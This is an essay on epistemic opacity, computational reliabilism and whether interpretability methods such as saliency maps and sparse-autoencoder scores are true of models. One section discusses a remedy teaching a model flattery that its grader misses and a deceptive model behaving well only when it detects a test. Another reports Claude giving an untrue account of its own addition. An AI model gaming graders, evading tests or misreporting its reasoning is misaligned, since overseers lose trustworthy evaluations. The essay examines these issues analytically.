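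Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, described the loss of understanding that comes with relying on computers as epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

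Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the process. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a blog essay, gives an example from the French Revolution, when Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of huge mathematical tables among many human "computers". Each needed to understand only their own step, so the whole process could be opaque to them even though the mathematician in charge could check it.

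Most computer simulations involve too many steps for a person to check. A machine that performs a billion operations a second completes 3.6 trillion in an hour, and a person checking one operation a second without sleeping would need about 114,000 years to check them all. Humphreys thought such a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. For a neural network, examining each step would not be enough to understand what the numbers represent. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) recounts Humphreys's later argument that a network's internal representations may not match any concepts that people have.

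The resulting problem, which Humphreys called the anthropocentric predicament, is that people have to understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities. In his hybrid scenario, machines do at least part of the science and people use it, so its models must suit both. In his automated scenario, machines do all the science, and human abilities no longer limit their representations or calculations. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting but expected science to stay hybrid in the near term, so he did not claim that people could stop evaluating results.

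The comparison with instruments supports only part of his position. An astronomer can use a radio telescope without knowing its electronics, but engineers do know them and can often predict when the readings will be wrong. The comparison therefore shows only that the user of a method need not understand it, not that nobody need understand it. Paul Thagard, in his review of *Extending Ourselves*, also suspects that Humphreys underestimated explanation compared with prediction, since even physicists want to know why the planets go round the sun. That is a good point about the aims of science, but someone who only needs to know where a planet will be next month can rely on a prediction without an explanation.

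### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed computational reliabilism to explain what could justify belief in opaque results, which Humphreys's 2009 paper had not done. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next is more likely to be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. For Durán and Formanek, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps.

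Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for reliability. The first combines verification, which checks that a program correctly solves the equations its designers chose, with validation, which compares its results with measurements of the real world. A weather simulation could pass verification but fail validation if it correctly solved the wrong equations. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether models with substantially different structures give the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to be an accident of one model's simplifications. Researchers can also consider how well similar methods have worked in the past and what experts know, though Durán and Formanek think expert knowledge is rather weak evidence by itself.

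Goldman's theory does not require anyone to know that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this is too permissive for science, so they require researchers to give reasons for trusting their tests. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* likewise says that people whose mistakes could have serious moral or legal consequences cannot simply assume a system is right. But the reasons for trusting one test may depend on other methods that also need support, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

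Verification is harder to apply to neural networks than to simulations. A simulation usually implements written equations or rules, so engineers can check the program against them. Engineers can also verify the program that trains a network, but for most tasks they have no equations to check the trained network against, so they rely more on validation.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning. He groups the evidence for reliability into technical performance, the use of sound scientific concepts and practices, and scrutiny by research communities. He says a reliable system tends to give correct results across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not yet come up, so reliability is more than a track record.

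One of Durán's examples shows why technical performance is not enough. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had criminal convictions or were wanted by the police from people with no convictions. Durán reports that it classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly. The figure he cites, 0.954, is how often the network gives a random photograph from the first group a higher score than one from the second, but it is still high. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

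Durán nevertheless considers the system unreliable. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which nobody can read from a face, and the difference between the sets could have come from how people took or selected the photographs. He seems right, but his verdict rests on an understanding of crime, not on the test scores. Computational reliabilism removes the need to follow a method's steps, but people still have to understand the subject well enough to judge whether the tests make sense.

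### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors often rely on treatments they cannot explain. They gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain, and doctors still do not fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London used such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that medicine should judge AI systems mainly by their accuracy in careful tests, not by whether anyone can explain them.

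Explanations can also mislead doctors. They once gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, on the sensible theory that these heartbeats could lead to sudden death. In 1989 researchers reported from a randomised trial that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

London's comparison is a good reason not to demand an explanation before every use of a medical model, but it depends on how well test results apply in new settings. Human bodies respond to aspirin in broadly similar ways in different hospitals, whereas a model that reads X-rays may fail when a hospital buys a new scanner, even though its patients have not changed. A trial therefore supports using a model under the trial's conditions, and hospitals need to keep checking the model as those conditions change.

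The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a more general case against requiring interpretability. In a summary of her paper *Against Interpretability*, published under the same title, Pedeferri (2021) reports that Krishnan regards interpretability as a means to other ends, such as fairness and reliability, and thinks people should pursue those directly, with whatever tools work. A lender, for example, could test whether its model refuses equally creditworthy applicants from different groups at different rates, without looking inside the model.

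Krishnan also doubts that describing a network's internal causes would give people the reasons they want. If someone asks a person why they gave an answer, a description of that person's neurons is not a helpful reply. But a neurologist might want that description if a patient's answers suddenly stopped making sense. Similarly, the neurons that explain why CLIP mistook an apple for the object named on its label help people predict other mistakes.

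Some purposes also require an explanation. An applicant who wants to contest a loan decision gets little help from learning that the model is usually right. Krishnan's argument therefore works against requiring interpretability in general, but it does not show that people never need it. Pedeferri notes that Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

### Certified performance

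Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want researchers to spend less effort explaining opaque models after training and more certifying their performance. Experts in the relevant field would follow agreed protocols to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust (psychological confidence in a system) from reliance (practical dependence on consistent and checkable performance). Certification would support reliance whether or not users felt they understood the system.

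They mainly object to using a simpler second model to explain the first. If the second model were completely faithful, they argue, the first would no longer be opaque and would need no such explanation. They conclude that any second model is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. This argument is hasty, because an explanation can be faithful enough for a given purpose without being completely faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, and researchers can often measure how faithful it is.

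The proposal by Afroogh and colleagues includes technical analysis of how models work, and they accept that explanation tools can help developers find faults. They mainly oppose explanations meant to win users' trust without describing the model faithfully.

Certification is also limited when a prediction goes beyond established knowledge. The experts may then have to wait for the outcome, unless their field has a quicker independent check, such as a program that verifies formal proofs or a contest to predict unpublished laboratory results.

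### Where a good record falls short

Passing many tests is weaker evidence against rare failures than it may seem. Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without failing. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with this record satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which makes *p* about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 1,000 perfect tests, the failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent, so a system that makes a million decisions a year could get about 3,000 of them wrong. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Even these figures assume that future cases resemble the tested ones.

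Software that has been reliable may not stay reliable when conditions change, as the failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket showed in 1996. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, explains that the rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket had a different flight path, and a number related to its horizontal velocity became too large for the software's storage format, which could not hold anything above 32,767. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself less than a minute after launch. More flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the fault, but an engineer who knew how the software stored the number and how fast the new rocket would fly could have predicted it.

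Humphreys himself argued that counting successes was not enough, because one sufficiently serious error could make a system unreliable even if it was too rare to affect the statistics. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition system that almost always identifies the right suspect but implicates an innocent person. Durán replies that such errors occur when some of the evidence for reliability is missing, inadequate or incorrect, and that formal verification would have caught the Ariane fault. But people can't know before an accident which evidence is missing unless they have some idea of how the method could fail.

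A track record also does little to help engineers repair a system. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that when deep learning fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong and what should be fixed". The Ariane investigators, by contrast, could read the code. Engineers can retrain a network until it passes the test it failed, but without knowing the cause they cannot easily tell whether they have removed the fault or only changed which inputs trigger it.

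### Tracking and tracing

Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic about the place of scientists in research that uses machine learning. He describes their role in terms of "epistemic control", an idea he adapts from work on human control of autonomous weapons. It has two conditions, and scientists have more control the more fully a method meets them:

- **Tracking:** The method responds to standards that scientists in the field accept, and they can establish that it does.
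- **Tracing:** At least one scientist can follow how the method reached its outcome, in terms that the field accepts.

Ratti illustrates tracking and tracing with the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory technique for copying DNA. Tracking holds if each step meets biologists' current benchmarks. Tracing holds if a biologist can explain how the steps produced the final result.

In cancer genomics, the study of genetic changes in tumours, whether tracking succeeds depends on what biologists want to do. To explain a cancer, they need to know which molecules act on which others and how these interactions fit together. Tracking fails here because the models that predict best use so many features that nobody can match their parts to such a mechanism. If biologists only want to sort tumours into types, tracking succeeds even though the model is just as opaque, because they can compare its classes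 with clinical and laboratory measurements.

Tracing is harder. Ratti points out that people choose the data, the design and the measures of success, and can give reasons for these choices. They can therefore trace how they built the model, but not how it assigned a particular tumour to a class. This gap can also undermine tracking. Ratti describes image classifiers that detect cancer from irrelevant information. Such a classifier could match every laboratory result until it received images without that information. If someone could trace how it reached its answers, they could find the problem earlier.

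Ratti also argues that people have to decide what good performance means. Precision is the share of a model's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. One common score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as

*F* = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*),

where a higher *β* gives more weight to recall. Here are the scores for two invented tumour detectors:

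| Detector | Precision | Recall | Score with *β* = 0.5 | Score with *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

If detector A raises fewer false alarms and detector B misses fewer tumours, which one is better depends on how people weigh the harm from missed tumours against the harm from dangerous operations that follow false alarms, so more testing can't settle the question.

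The tools influence people's goals too. Opaque models are better at classifying tumours than at explaining them, so biologists who use the models may come to prioritise classification over explanation. Ratti thinks this can happen without anyone noticing. A performance certificate would not reveal the change, because it covers only how well a model does the task people have chosen.

### When AI systems do the research

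Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) also reply to Humphreys in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?* They argue that machines displace scientists by degrees, and that people cannot hand over creating, testing and interpreting machine-learning results to machine learning itself. Work by automated researchers casts some doubt on this claim. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures (ways that models behave contrary to their developers' intentions).

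People can rely on a result of this kind without following everything the automated researchers did, but they need evidence that the test detects the failure, that the failure became rarer in new cases, and that the remedy did not cause a worse problem. Suppose the failure is flattery, and a second model grades the answers for it. A remedy might make the first model more honest or teach it kinds of flattery that the grader misses, and the score would improve either way. To tell which happened, someone has to understand what counts as flattery and how the grader could miss it, and then read some of the answers.

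In Ratti's terms, this person is checking tracking, without needing to trace how the remedy works. Deception is harder to check this way because a deceptive model might behave well only when it detects a test. Researchers would need tests the model could not detect, or evidence from inside the model about why it behaved well.

Ten successes are also a small sample. Even if the automated researchers had made no other attempts, their failure rate on similar problems could still be as high as 26 per cent by the earlier calculation. People can confirm that a remedy works only if they can measure the failure it is meant to fix, so these successes are poor evidence about failures that nobody knows how to measure.

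Automated researchers could also design the tests. That would bring research closer to Humphreys's automated scenario, but anyone deciding whether to release the resulting model would still need a reason to trust the tests. If that reason came from another AI system, they would need a reason to trust that system too, which would extend the chain that Durán and Formanek could not end.

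## Whether explanations that satisfy people are true of the model

Critics of anthropocentric standards think that researchers who look for explanations they find satisfying lose sight of the main goals of the scientific work, which are to predict what a model will do on new inputs, locate the internal causes of its behaviour, change the behaviour by intervening on those causes, and discover something new.

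The claim combines three criticisms that need different evidence. Researchers may accept wrong explanations because they sound right, overlook true ones because they are unfamiliar, or put effort into making models readable when that effort would achieve more elsewhere. For example, showing that an explanation of an image classifier is false does not show that a better but less familiar one exists.

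### Maps that barely depended on the network

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. For a picture of a bird, the map usually highlights the bird, so it looks right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced its weights with random numbers, either in one layer alone or in successive layers until the whole network was random, and compared the maps before and after.

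They explain the reasoning with a model that has only two inputs,

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

The weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) show how sensitive the output is to each input. If they are (3, 1), the first input matters three times as much as the second. If replacing them at random gives (0.2, 2), the second matters ten times as much as the first. An explanation that still ranked the first input as more important would not describe the model.

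*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the popular methods that failed in this way. Their maps can look like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines. An edge detector will outline a bird without using any classifier, and a person who sees the outline may well assume that the classifier relied on it.

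*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the task. When a picture contains a single object, maps for trained and random networks may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed the test, because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. The original failure still shows that people could not tell from a map's appearance whether it described the network, but it does not prove that the method is always useless.

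### People believed explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how explanations affect people's judgement of a model's predictions. They tested four explanation methods in 19 studies with 950 participants recruited online. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of an image to "prototypes", which are patches of training images. Most of the studies used photographs of birds that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and they hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

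In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct:

| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With GradCAM, participants were almost as likely to believe a wrong prediction as a correct one. If half of a model's predictions were wrong, about 48 per cent of the predictions they accepted would be wrong. Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

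Participants judged whether the model was right about the bird, so these results do not show that the explanations were unfaithful, though they are often cited as evidence that explanations mislead. A heatmap can correctly show why a model mistook one finch for another.

Another task comes closer to testing what people learned about the model. Participants saw four heatmaps, one for each possible species, and had to say which species the model had chosen. BagNet always chooses the species whose heatmap shows the most evidence, so its explanation is faithful by design and the heatmaps showed the answer. Participants were right only 50.4 per cent of the time when the model was correct and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong, against 25 per cent for guessing. People who define interpretability by human understanding would point out that an explanation can also be true of the model without helping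 people understand it.

Explanations may not help professionals either. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study in which fraud analysts reviewing real online purchases made no better decisions with three common explanation methods (LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter) than with the model's score alone. In a second study, participants matched documents, as a stand-in for choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Most of those who saw explanations found the highlighted text helpful, but they made worse decisions. A tool that gave information about the task instead of the model, by highlighting similar passages in the two documents, did help.

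### Language models as judges of features

A sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, far too many for people to examine. Researchers therefore use language models both to describe the features and to judge the descriptions. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. A second model then has to use that description on other passages, and its success becomes the feature's score. There are three common versions:

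| Score | What the second model does |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is on each token |
| Detection | Says which passages activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description |

This is a stricter test than asking whether a description sounds good, because the second model's answers have to match real activations. Some studies use a looser test. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads a feature's strongest examples, describes the feature and scores it against a written rubric. The researchers checked these scores against human annotators. This tests whether GPT-4o can stand in for human readers, but not whether those readers are right about the feature.

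Simulation, detection and fuzzing all measure how well a description predicts where a feature is active. None of them changes the feature to see how the model responds, so a description could get a perfect score even if the feature didn't affect any output. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents a tool that describes features' effects on the output. Its descriptions of these effects scored 66.7 per cent, compared with 27.8 per cent for an earlier method, although a language model judged part of that score as well.

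Automated scores did much to make sparse autoencoders popular. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the autoencoders' features outscored several alternatives, including random directions in the model's activations. Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on how much such comparisons can show.

The first concerns a shortcut in the test material. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2. Each passage that activated a feature was 17 tokens long and usually centred on the token where the feature was strongest, so the ninth token was nearly always marked. In the other passages it was almost never marked. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect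 score is 1. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838.

Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code because nobody had stored them. If the software had placed the marks in the inactive passages at random, the rule would have scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a rule that only counted the marks, regardless of position, scored 0.969. The language models do not seem to have exploited the central position, although only 16 cases per model could have shown whether they did.

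However, the descriptions did contain real information. Chen also cut passages at random places, which removed the clue, and had a commercial model predict the activations of 49 features. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it saw the right descriptions and 0.013 when it saw descriptions of other features. A correlation of 0.331 accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation, so the descriptions left most of the features' behaviour unexplained.

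The other study asked whether a feature gets the same score twice. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the source of the text, the sample of passages, the model that wrote the description and the wording. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

reliability = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within each feature).

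Reliability above 0.75 counts as good. With a new sample of passages from the same source and no other change, reliability was about zero for simulation and below 0.2 for detection in both of the language models studied. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. The ranking of features changed this much even though the average scores hardly did.

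Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. When a paper reports a better score for a new design, the improvement may therefore come from its testing procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues say they tested whether the scores are consistent, not whether they capture interpretability. But an inconsistent score for a single feature is poor evidence about that feature.

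### Good scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind the saliency tests to sparse autoencoders. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of both the random and the trained models, and had a language model describe and score 100 features from each.

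The trained and random versions scored similarly in many settings. Their fuzzing results overlapped for the largest model, while the gap was wider for the smaller models. As a control, a trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token, so the same word never produced the same input twice. Its features scored close to chance, which shows that the scoring method could detect an absence of structure.

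A random network can have features that people can describe, because it still treats the same word in the same way each time, at least to begin with. If "papers" always produces a similar pattern of activations, an autoencoder can learn a feature for that pattern, and the description "the word 'papers'" will predict the feature's activations very well. Heap and colleagues found a feature of this kind in an untrained network. The description is true, but its high score doesn't show that the network had learned anything about papers.

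Other descriptions were wrong. One feature of a random network was most active on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. A reader who saw only the description might think the network had a concept of ownership.

A simple measure did separate the networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

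*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *i*. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different words has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models it tended to stay lower. Some features of the trained models also had both high entropy and good scores, so they responded to many words that still fitted a single description.

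Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, but they do not conclude that the autoencoders find nothing real. Their main score was fuzzing, which Van der Ben and colleagues found to be the least dependable score. That problem mostly affects individual features rather than averages, however, and detection gave a similar result.

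Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, called "soft-frozen", each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to where it started. These are their headline results for trained and partly random autoencoders, where a higher score is better:

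| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact by changing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test is the most surprising because it intervenes on the model. Researchers might replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit would change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer about the language spoken there would still be French. If partly random features work as well as trained ones for such edits, a successful edit does not show that an autoencoder has found the units the model uses.

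The soft-frozen directions were only partly random, because they could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which leaves a good deal of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the random directions completely, the score for rebuilding activations fell to 0.58 and the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6. The near-equality in the table therefore depends on allowing some learning.

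They also tested the autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Three of the four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones. This shows that bad tests of explanations are not always anthropocentric. The 71 per cent figure gave a misleading impression of success, even though it is a purely mathematical comparison with the activations and involves no judgement by a person or language model.

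### Claude's account of its addition

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that computed its last digit. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by several units without changing the result.

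When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school. New Savanna's *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), a blog post about a video on this research, quotes Claude's reply that it added 6 and 9 to make 15 and "carried the 1". The training data presumably contained many explanations of addition by people who did carry the 1, and Claude gave the same kind of explanation.

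Claude's account is a clear case of a plausible explanation that is untrue of the model. Almost any reader would have accepted it, since the answer was correct and the method it described works. But it could lead to wrong predictions. Someone who believed it would expect Claude to make a careless pupil's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry and answering 85. The parallel paths could fail differently, for instance by getting the last digit right but estimating the size poorly.

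The blog post's title also says that Claude "lacks self-awareness". One mistaken account isn't enough to show that, because a model might report some of its internal states correctly and others incorrectly.

The small network that adds by rotation is weaker evidence that researchers overlook unfamiliar methods, because they found its method and can explain it in two sentences. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a similar finding in Llama 3.1 8B. The model adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers, and can use this method to work out that six months after August is February. Most people don't add this way, but they can understand how it works.

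### Readable explanations that made correct predictions

There is also good evidence that explanations in human terms can be true of a model. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found features that they labelled "Texas" and others that promoted naming a capital. If the labels were right, replacing the Texas features with those for California should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, and *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article on the research, reports that it did.

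This is a demanding test. Damaging a network at random often changes its answer, but the labels predicted which of thousands of possible words the network would produce instead. The plain-English explanation helped the researchers make predictions, locate a cause and intervene.

The same group found features that seemed to mark a name as familiar. When they activated these features while asking Claude which sport an invented person played, Claude named a sport instead of declining to answer. The researchers' labels captured part of the mechanism, but not every prediction was correct. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude refuse a question it could answer, and the researchers often had to push features well beyond their normal strength to get an effect.

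Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the image patches that activate each neuron most strongly and pass them to CLIP, the model that classified an apple by the word on its paper label. CLIP turns each patch into a list of numbers, and patches with similar content get similar lists. The researchers use these lists to compute measures such as "clarity", which is high if a neuron's patches resemble one another, and "polysemanticity", which is high if they fall into unrelated groups.

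The measures had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements. A correlation of 0.74 accounts for about 55 per cent of the variation, so a computer could do much of the work of human raters. But this shows only that people and CLIP tend to agree on whether a set of patches has a common theme, which is unsurprising, since CLIP learned from pictures and text that people put online.

Suppose the 30 image patches that activate a neuron most strongly all show dogs. People and CLIP will both rate the neuron as very clear, but that leaves open what it does. It may also respond weakly to thousands of other things, or it may have no effect when the network classifies dogs. Dreyer and colleagues use a separate calculation to estimate how much each neuron contributes to a decision. They also sort neurons into those that match an expected concept, those that match a known irrelevant one, and those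 that match neither, which gives researchers a list of unexpected neurons to investigate.

### Practical tasks and the turn to pragmatism

Korznikov and colleagues mention a growing number of negative results from attempts to put sparse autoencoders to practical use. One of the best known came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025. The team wanted to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, and compared classifiers built from autoencoder features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights fit to labelled examples.

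The linear probe worked much better than a single autoencoder feature. Combining several features helped, but the combination still generalised less well than the probe to unfamiliar kinds of request. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, although it still thought they could be useful for exploring a model without knowing what to look for.

In December 2025 the team, led by Neel Nanda, announced a broader change to what it called pragmatic interpretability. It would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on tasks with a clear outcome, and try simple methods before complicated ones. A complete account of a network's mechanisms would no longer be its main aim.

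Critics could cite this as an admission that the field had misdirected its effort. It may have, but human concepts don't seem to have been the cause. The probe, which performed better than the autoencoder, started from a human concept because it relied on people to label requests as harmful. The autoencoder found its features without labels. However, the probe does not explain how the model recognises harmful requests, so it is more useful for prediction than for locating causes.

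### How far the charge of distraction holds

There is strong evidence that people accept wrong explanations. Researchers have tested saliency maps, descriptions of features and a model's account of its own arithmetic against the network, and in each case the test exposed a problem that a reader could not see. This is a reason not to measure faithfulness by readers' approval or a language model's imitation of it. Researchers can still write explanations in English, since the one for the Dallas example was in English and passed a difficult test.

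There is some evidence that researchers overlook unfamiliar explanations. The ScopeSAE study scored only features that had already passed a filter for interpretability. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that Cunningham and colleagues found lower scores in later layers, possibly because features there are more complex or are better described by their effects on the output than by the inputs that activate them. A researcher who discarded low-scoring features would lose many of these, but nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the discarded features matter.

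An experiment could find out. Researchers would pick several thousand features at random, without first removing the ones that were hard to describe. They would delete each feature in turn and measure how much the model's output changed, using random directions of the same size for comparison, much as *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares the effects of amplifying a feature with those of amplifying random ones. Each feature would then fall into one of four groups:

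| | Deleting it changes the output a lot | Deleting it changes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Good description** | A useful explanation | True but unimportant |
| **Poor description** | Possibly overlooked | Safe to ignore for now |

If the features with poor descriptions accounted for a large share of the total effect, the charge would be right. Before accepting it, the researchers should have other language models and human experts try to improve those descriptions, since the original labeller may simply have done a poor job. They should also repeat the test with several autoencoders, because the features one autoencoder finds may not be the model's own.

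It is harder to establish whether researchers have put their effort in the wrong place, because that depends on what they would have achieved by working differently. The negative results show that some popular tools did worse than simpler ones on particular tasks. They do not show how much of that was due to insisting on human vocabulary and how much to the ordinary risk that a method will not work.

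A controlled experiment could compare three sets of rules for interpreting models. Engineers would plant faults in several models, so that they knew the true causes, and randomly assign each research team to one set of rules. Some teams could use only internal features with tested English descriptions. Others could use any internal quantity, named or not. The rest could use only linear probes and tests of the model's behaviour. All teams would have the same time and computing power to predict failures on new inputs, find their causes and repair them. The engineers could also plant an undisclosed fault to see which teams found it.

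If the teams that could use unnamed quantities did clearly better than those restricted to English descriptions, the demand for human vocabulary would be holding research back. If both did worse than the teams with probes and behavioural tests, the problem would be the current methods for looking inside models, regardless of the words researchers use to describe what they find.

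## Whether models use concepts that people lack

A quantity inside a model may lack an English name because it tracks a signal that people cannot perceive, or because it is a concept that people could learn but don't have yet. It could also be an alien concept, which matters to the model's behaviour but which people could never understand. Evidence for one of these possibilities is not evidence for the next. Bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers that are invisible to people, but a botanist with the right camera can photograph the markings and explain what they do. Nobody had the concept of an imaginary number in 1400, and students now learn it at school. Neither example is evidence that there are concepts people could never learn.

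### Patterns in images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, such as a photograph of a dog that still looks like a dog to people but that the classifier labels "cat". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that classifiers make these errors because they rely on patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as glitches.

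They defined these patterns mathematically. Suppose there are two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and a feature *f* assigns a number to each image *x*. The feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change *δ* to each image:

average of min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) > 0.

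A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

A pattern can be informative, easily disrupted and invisible to people. In an invented example, each picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. The pixels are on average half a level brighter than a fixed midpoint in pictures of cats and half a level darker in pictures of dogs, but each pixel also varies independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 levels. Nobody could see a difference of half a level. A program that checked the average brightness would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, because averaging 10,000 pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 levels. Darkening every pixel of a cat picture by one level would almost always fool the program, but a person would see the same cat.

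To test whether real classifiers learn such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a different class, chosen at random, and then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on an obvious dog. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. In a harder version, they replaced each image's original class with the next one on a fixed list, so the visible content of each training image pointed to the wrong answer.

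| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (photographs, 9 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 10 or 11 per cent of the time. The visible content was useless or misleading, so the new classifiers must have learned from the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues warned that an explanation method that hides whatever looks meaningless to people may also hide what a classifier depends on.

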